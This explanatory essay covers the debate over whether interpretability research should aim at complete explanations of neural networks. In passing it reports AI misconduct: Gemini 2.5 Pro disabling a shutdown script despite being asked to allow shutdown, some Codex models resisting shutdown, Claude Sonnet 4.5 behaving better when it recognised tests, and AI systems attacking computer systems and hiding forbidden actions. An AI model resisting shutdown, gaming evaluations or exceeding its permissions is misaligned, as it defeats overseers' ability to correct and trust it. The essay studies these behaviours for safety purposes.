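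The account of carrying the 1 shows that a model can describe a familiar method instead of the one it used. A subtler case arose in research on the Jacobian lens. Researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and began its answer for it with a claim to have detected one. Nobody had implanted anything, but the most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. The word therefore matched something in the activations, but the claim about an implanted thought was false. When the researchers did implant a word, the model named it in most trials.

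A description of an activation should be better than one written by a model that has seen only the prompt. It should also change when researchers substitute an activation from another prompt. Researchers can also have a second model rebuild the activation from the description. Good reconstruction shows that the text contains information about the activation, though two models trained together might use words in ways that mislead a human reader. None of these checks shows that the original model uses the information. To show that, researchers still have to intervene on the model.

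The Jacobian lens scores words with a fixed formula, so its output can't contain an invented explanation. But it always ranks some word first, even when the activation represents nothing the vocabulary can express. People may then invent an explanation themselves when they connect the words.

### Share, prompts and predictions

One test of a partial account is how much of the computation it explains. For an attribution graph, this should be measured on the diagram that readers see. Ameisen and colleagues scored their full and pruned graphs but deliberately did not score the simplified diagrams, which leave out dull but necessary features such as "this is a maths problem". For a lens, the share of variance explained can be misleadingly low, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect. The share of answers that change as predicted is more useful, provided that it includes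 the failures.

Judging a partial account requires knowing which prompts the researchers tried and how they chose the ones they published. In one of the best-known examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet, and features for "rabbit" are active before it starts the line that ends with that word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. There is therefore good evidence that Claude sometimes plans its rhymes, but not that it always does.

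A partial account can be judged by what it predicted before it was tested. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, which makes it harder to fit the account to the results. But Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier to get a positive result. Lindsey and colleagues also tested their account of the poems on new material. They added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

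According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Hanna and Ameisen have since studied planned rhymes with two conditions that could prove the claim wrong. The features must predict the word before the model writes it, and they must causally affect that word. The specificity of a prediction also matters, because many accounts predict that suppressing "Texas" makes "Austin" less likely, but far fewer predict that replacing it with "California" makes the model answer "Sacramento".

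## Deciding how complete an account needs to be

The account of Dallas, Texas and Austin correctly predicted the answer "Sacramento", but it left most of the model unexplained. A team with such a partial account can try to explain the rest, or use what it has to answer a practical question.

Leading teams long aimed to explain trained neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up that aim, and Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. Meanwhile, Leo Gao at OpenAI and Nick Cammarata at Goodfire argued that the aim was still realistic.

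### The case for explaining everything

In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability work concentrated on superposition. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described this work as laying a foundation and set out what he hoped overcoming superposition would make possible, including a way to scale the work to large models.

A complete explanation of a model could reveal dangers nobody thought to test for. Suppose a model writes slightly less secure code whenever the customer is a hospital. Developers would be unlikely to test for this, but someone who examined all of the model's mechanisms would find it. Amodei worries that if developers don't know why a model does what it does, it could seek power or deceive people without their being able to detect it. He also sees opacity as a barrier to using AI in fields such as finance and healthcare, where the law can require an explanation.

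Amodei thinks nobody can stop progress in AI, but people can still change the order in which things are built. This makes interpretability urgent, because it is most useful if it arrives before the most powerful systems do. His essay is a weaker argument for completeness than for urgency. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's target was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and a team could meet that target without explaining the whole model.

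A complete account could also support guarantees. To show that a model never does something, researchers have to deal with every part that might do it. They have done this with compact proofs, but so far only for tiny networks.

Finally, an explanation can hold in situations that a test did not cover. The circuit that OpenAI researchers found for closing brackets implied that their model would fail on very long nested lists, and it did. Nobody could have predicted that failure from a high score on ordinary lists. For the same reason, developers who know why a safeguard works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

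Gao published his defence, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), as a personal opinion four days after DeepMind's announcement. He defines the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work, and disputes claims that it is dead. His evidence is that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that pass stricter tests, including circuits in his own team's weight-sparse models. He also argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on, as in debugging a program. This is a persuasive reason to study mechanisms, but a programmer looking for one bug rarely needs to understand the whole program.

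Cammarata is optimistic for a different reason. If superposition was mostly a misreading of the evidence, the groundwork Olah wanted to do first is largely unnecessary. Researchers can start with the network's own neurons and circuits, and AI agents can run the experiments that test each explanation. Work that would have taken people centuries might then become feasible. But the account would be no shorter, and a person or another model would still have to draw conclusions from descriptions of hundreds of thousands of neurons and the connections between them.

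### Google DeepMind's change of course

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse engineer whole networks. Their ultimate goal is that the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) goes well. They now choose projects by working backwards from it, and illustrate the procedure with models that recognise tests:

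1. Identify something that would help. Developers need to be able to evaluate how well aligned future models are, meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended.
2. Choose a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal on the way there. In this case, it is to stop models from acting differently when someone tests them.
3. Choose a proxy task, which researchers can attempt on today's models and which gives a clear result. For instance, they can take a current model that behaves better when it recognises a test, and try to remove the difference.

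A proxy task is worth using only if success on it would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the North Star. They then try the simplest methods first and develop more complicated ones only if those fail, an approach they call method minimalism. The simple methods include rewording the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a probe, and steering (adding a direction to the model's activations or subtracting one).

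Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed this recognition with a simple steering vector, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Nanda (2025) argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that none of the years interpretability researchers had spent on ambitious reverse engineering helped here. The researchers still understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5 when they fixed the test.

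A second example used no access to the model's internals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script in the terminal, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion, because it could not both finish the maths and let itself be shut down. To test this, the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, and Gemini then always complied.

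The explanation is good for Gemini, where a specific prediction came true, but it may not apply to other models. When the research group Palisade tried the same clarification on some of OpenAI's Codex models, those models still occasionally resisted. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had no access to them, so they could only guess why.

They give two main reasons for the change. One is that models now do things that are worth investigating. Earlier models did not noticeably scheme, recognise tests or exploit flaws in how they were graded, so there was nothing to practise on. The other is disappointment with ambitious work, including their own. They list several obstacles that they don't expect to disappear soon:

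- A modern model's behaviour depends on random sampling, long conversations and the tools it calls, all of which make the computation more complicated.
- Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to read.
- Learned dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with substantial errors.
- Networks designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for leading models.

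The team's experience with autoencoders also mattered. In the first half of 2024, they improved the reconstruction scores but learned little about whether the method was useful, because nobody knew how small the error had to be. They learned more once they gave the autoencoders tasks.

Nanda was already moving in this direction in July 2025, when he said in an interview that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want (quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). His interviewer, Wiblin, suggests a lower standard in his summary, of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time and relying on other techniques to fill the gaps.

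Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that the new work is no longer mechanistic interpretability. They call work mechanistic if it uses a model's internals, and interpretability if it aims at understanding. Their team used to do only work that met both criteria, but now accepts work that meets either. Steering Sonnet 4.5 used the model's internals, but mainly to control it. The Gemini study aimed at understanding, but used the prompt and the written reasoning rather than the internals. Neither produced a mechanistic account of the behaviour.

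They also don't want ambitious work to stop. They call it one bet among several and accept that it might succeed with more time and investment. Their claim is about where one additional researcher would do the most good. They would, however, judge ambitious projects like any others, by whether the results help with a task. They answer "Maybe?" to the question of whether they are just giving up, and explain that they have given up on complete reverse engineering but still want what it was meant to achieve.

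### Anthropic's change a year later

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported a comparable shift at Anthropic. The team had mainly been working on a long-term effort to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that it expects to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also studies how models think at different levels of abstraction and how training generalises.

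The reasons are more practical than DeepMind's. Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do, and Anthropic's new Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team has helped investigate such incidents, including one during cybersecurity testing with the UK's AI Security Institute. These investigations often depend on working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act that way.

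An investigator looking for the cause of something a network has already done can use a partial account. The account has to cover the causes of that one action, but it can leave out the rest of the network.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one of Anthropic's newer tools in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They checked these findings with other methods, since a description that allows good reconstruction can still mislead.

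Anthropic and DeepMind use tasks differently. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, who discussed Anthropic's approach with Lindsey, his team starts with an interesting question and tries many things until it understands what is going on. The team finds an objective task useful as a final check, but Lindsey has not found tasks very helpful during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think his team is unusually successful with this approach and don't expect most researchers to manage it.

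OpenAI has meanwhile shown interest in the more optimistic view of networks. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This interest suggests that studying networks neuron by neuron could attract substantial investment even as two of the best-known teams put their effort elsewhere, though it isn't evidence that Cammarata is right.

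### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay that responds to DeepMind's statement, argues that researchers cannot pursue tasks and understanding together. Interpretability methods take extra work, but on a task they are compared with black-box methods that don't require it. The methods that remain in use are therefore those that perform best, whether or not they explain anything. The essay argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the describing model may invent the thoughts it reports. It advises researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

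In DeepMind's statement, Nanda, Engels and colleagues anticipate part of this by pointing out that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. The task can also be to make a correct prediction, such as naming the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from behaving deceptively. They agree that a score can mislead. A lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

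The essay underrates the usefulness of natural language autoencoders. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with these autoencoders did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. The essay's criticism is more convincing when it concerns understanding, because a description that helps an agent find a hidden goal may still misstate how the model works.

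Unlearning methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, for example about cyberattacks, and developers usually judge them by how badly the model then scores on questions about it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the neurons of models trained this way and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied only on the score might have released such a model, and someone could perhaps have recovered the knowledge. This supports the critics' view that a score is no substitute for knowing the mechanism. But Shone and Dunlap found the problem without a complete account, which supports DeepMind's side.

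Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. If detection had been the only test, a team might well have dropped neurons before trying them on unlearning.

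Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a broader criticism in the comments on DeepMind's statement. He thinks that asking in advance how research will have an impact steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them, and a rule that work must prove useful within ten years would have served them badly. Another commenter replied that research driven by curiosity also produced much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about.

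Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and say their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. They leave some room for curiosity but set a time limit, ideally two weeks. After that, researchers must either look for a task that confirms what they have found or consciously decide to continue. They think it is harder to know which ideas are great than to persevere with one. Newton's example doesn't help researchers recognize great ideas, because it leaves out everyone who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing.

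Nanda, Engels and colleagues think the field already has too much curiosity-driven work, since researchers enjoy it most, but they admit that they find it hard to tell whether complete reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded. The evidence that there is too much curiosity-driven work is thin. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 33 papers on reverse engineering for 2025, compared with 11 on detecting lies and deception and 9 on extracting a model's hidden knowledge, but these counts can't show whether the reverse engineering category is too large.

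### Sceptics of the whole programme

Some critics think the change should have come much earlier. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote in a comment on DeepMind's statement that he had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and had deliberately left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. In 2025, he and Laura Hiscott published an article calling the search for mechanistic explanations misguided. He considers the disappointing outcome foreseeable and blames the safety community's excessive deference to prominent people, Olah in particular. Many readers disagreed with the comment. Deference might explain why so many people joined the programme, but it doesn't affect whether networks can be reverse engineered.

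Stephen Casper's position is closer to DeepMind's. Nanda, Engels and colleagues name him, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt among those who argued for a pragmatic approach before they did. They mention this partly to answer the suspicion that they changed course because they had to prove themselves useful to Google, since people outside the AI companies had reached similar conclusions without that incentive.

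Other sceptics say that interpretability has contributed little to the rapid progress in AI. Chris Potts replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that there are many counterexamples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found the best image classifier of its time by using a method for attributing a classifier's decisions. The discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers, and work on causal abstraction improved methods of steering language models.

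These examples refute the claim that interpretability is useless, but they don't support the case for complete accounts, because they all came from partial knowledge of a network. Most also made models more capable, which is different from making them safer.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

The largest factual disagreement is about what is left once researchers have explained the easy parts. Nanda, Engels and colleagues suspect networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the most important influences on behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. They think the field's successes come from the legible part and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. Cammarata expects much less mess. In the groups of neurons he has examined most closely, he estimates that about 97% don't mix unrelated things when strongly active,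 though he warns that the samples are small.

Researchers could test this by replacing the activity of many neurons at once with the activity that the neurons' descriptions predict. If the optimists are right, the model should keep working. If the errors accumulate until the model fails, the tail matters. Tigges and colleagues have so far made this replacement for single neurons.

Researchers also disagree about whether lessons from small networks carry over to large ones. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind hold projects on toy models, and even on GPT-2 small, to a higher standard because the results may be quirks of artificial systems. ARC regards understanding its tiny networks as practically a prerequisite for understanding large ones. ARC's view would gain support if an explanation worked out on a small network were then confirmed in a leading model. Repeated failures to transfer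 would favor DeepMind's caution.

Timelines to AGI also matter, but less than one might expect. Nanda, Engels and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years, and put particular weight on the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. Someone confident that AGI is much further off will feel less urgency, but the group maintains that frequent feedback would speed up research even if AGI were 20 years away. Timelines matter more for ambitious work, because a complete account that arrives too late is of little use for safety. AI agents that can do most of the reverse engineering might shorten a programme of several decades to a few years, but they would also speed up the development of the systems that people want to understand.

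A team with a fixed number of researchers has to decide how many should work on the next incident and how many on a complete account. Some people think the odds of catastrophe shouldn't affect this choice. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, argues that being able to read AI systems is worthwhile whether the risk is high or low, and that the odds should determine only how much to spend on it. This is a good argument for interpretability in general, but both sides could accept it, so it doesn't settle how to divide the researchers.

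### What the account is for

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had perfect evidence about how readable networks are. In the discussion below DeepMind's statement, Ngo said he wants scientific approaches to alignment, and that one sign of such an approach is that people would know in advance that it works. He accepts that what he calls engineering approaches might reduce the risk, but thinks this involves getting lucky. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from incremental work, which could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can be sure of this beforehand. Ngo and Shah disagree about how important it is to know in advance that an approach works.

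Showing that a model is dangerous requires a less complete account than showing that it is safe. Henry quotes Nanda as being optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little." One well-tested mechanism is enough to show that a model deceives its users, but showing that it doesn't requires an account of everything that could produce deception, or at least a limit on what the unexplained part of the model can do.

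How much gaps in an account matter depends on how often the model misbehaves. Suppose a monitor has a 90% chance of detecting each instance of misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves 100 times in a year, and the monitor's misses are unrelated, the monitor will catch about 90 cases and the developers will find out. But if the monitor can't represent the relevant concept, it may miss all 100. If the model misbehaves only once, at a moment when it can do serious harm, there is a 10% chance that nobody will notice.

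A team can therefore start from the conclusion it wants to draw:

| Conclusion | What the account has to cover |
|---|---|
| The model disabled the shutdown script because it was confused about its instructions | The cause of one behaviour, with a test that could have ruled it out |
| The model recognises tests and behaves differently because of it | One representation and its effect on behaviour |
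| The monitor catches most attempts to deceive users | No mechanism is strictly necessary, but the test cases must resemble real attempts |
| The safeguard will also work on the next model | Why the safeguard works, and whether the next model shares the mechanism |
| The model will never deceive its users | Every mechanism that could lead to deception, or a proven limit on the effects of those left out |

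The result for Sonnet 4.5 belongs in the second row, but even there the account has a gap. Subtracting the steering vector might have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. But the vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues raise this possibility and think it unlikely. Anthropic could safely conclude that it shouldn't trust its original score of 0%. To treat 8% as the model's true rate of misbehaviour, it would need to know more about what the vector does.
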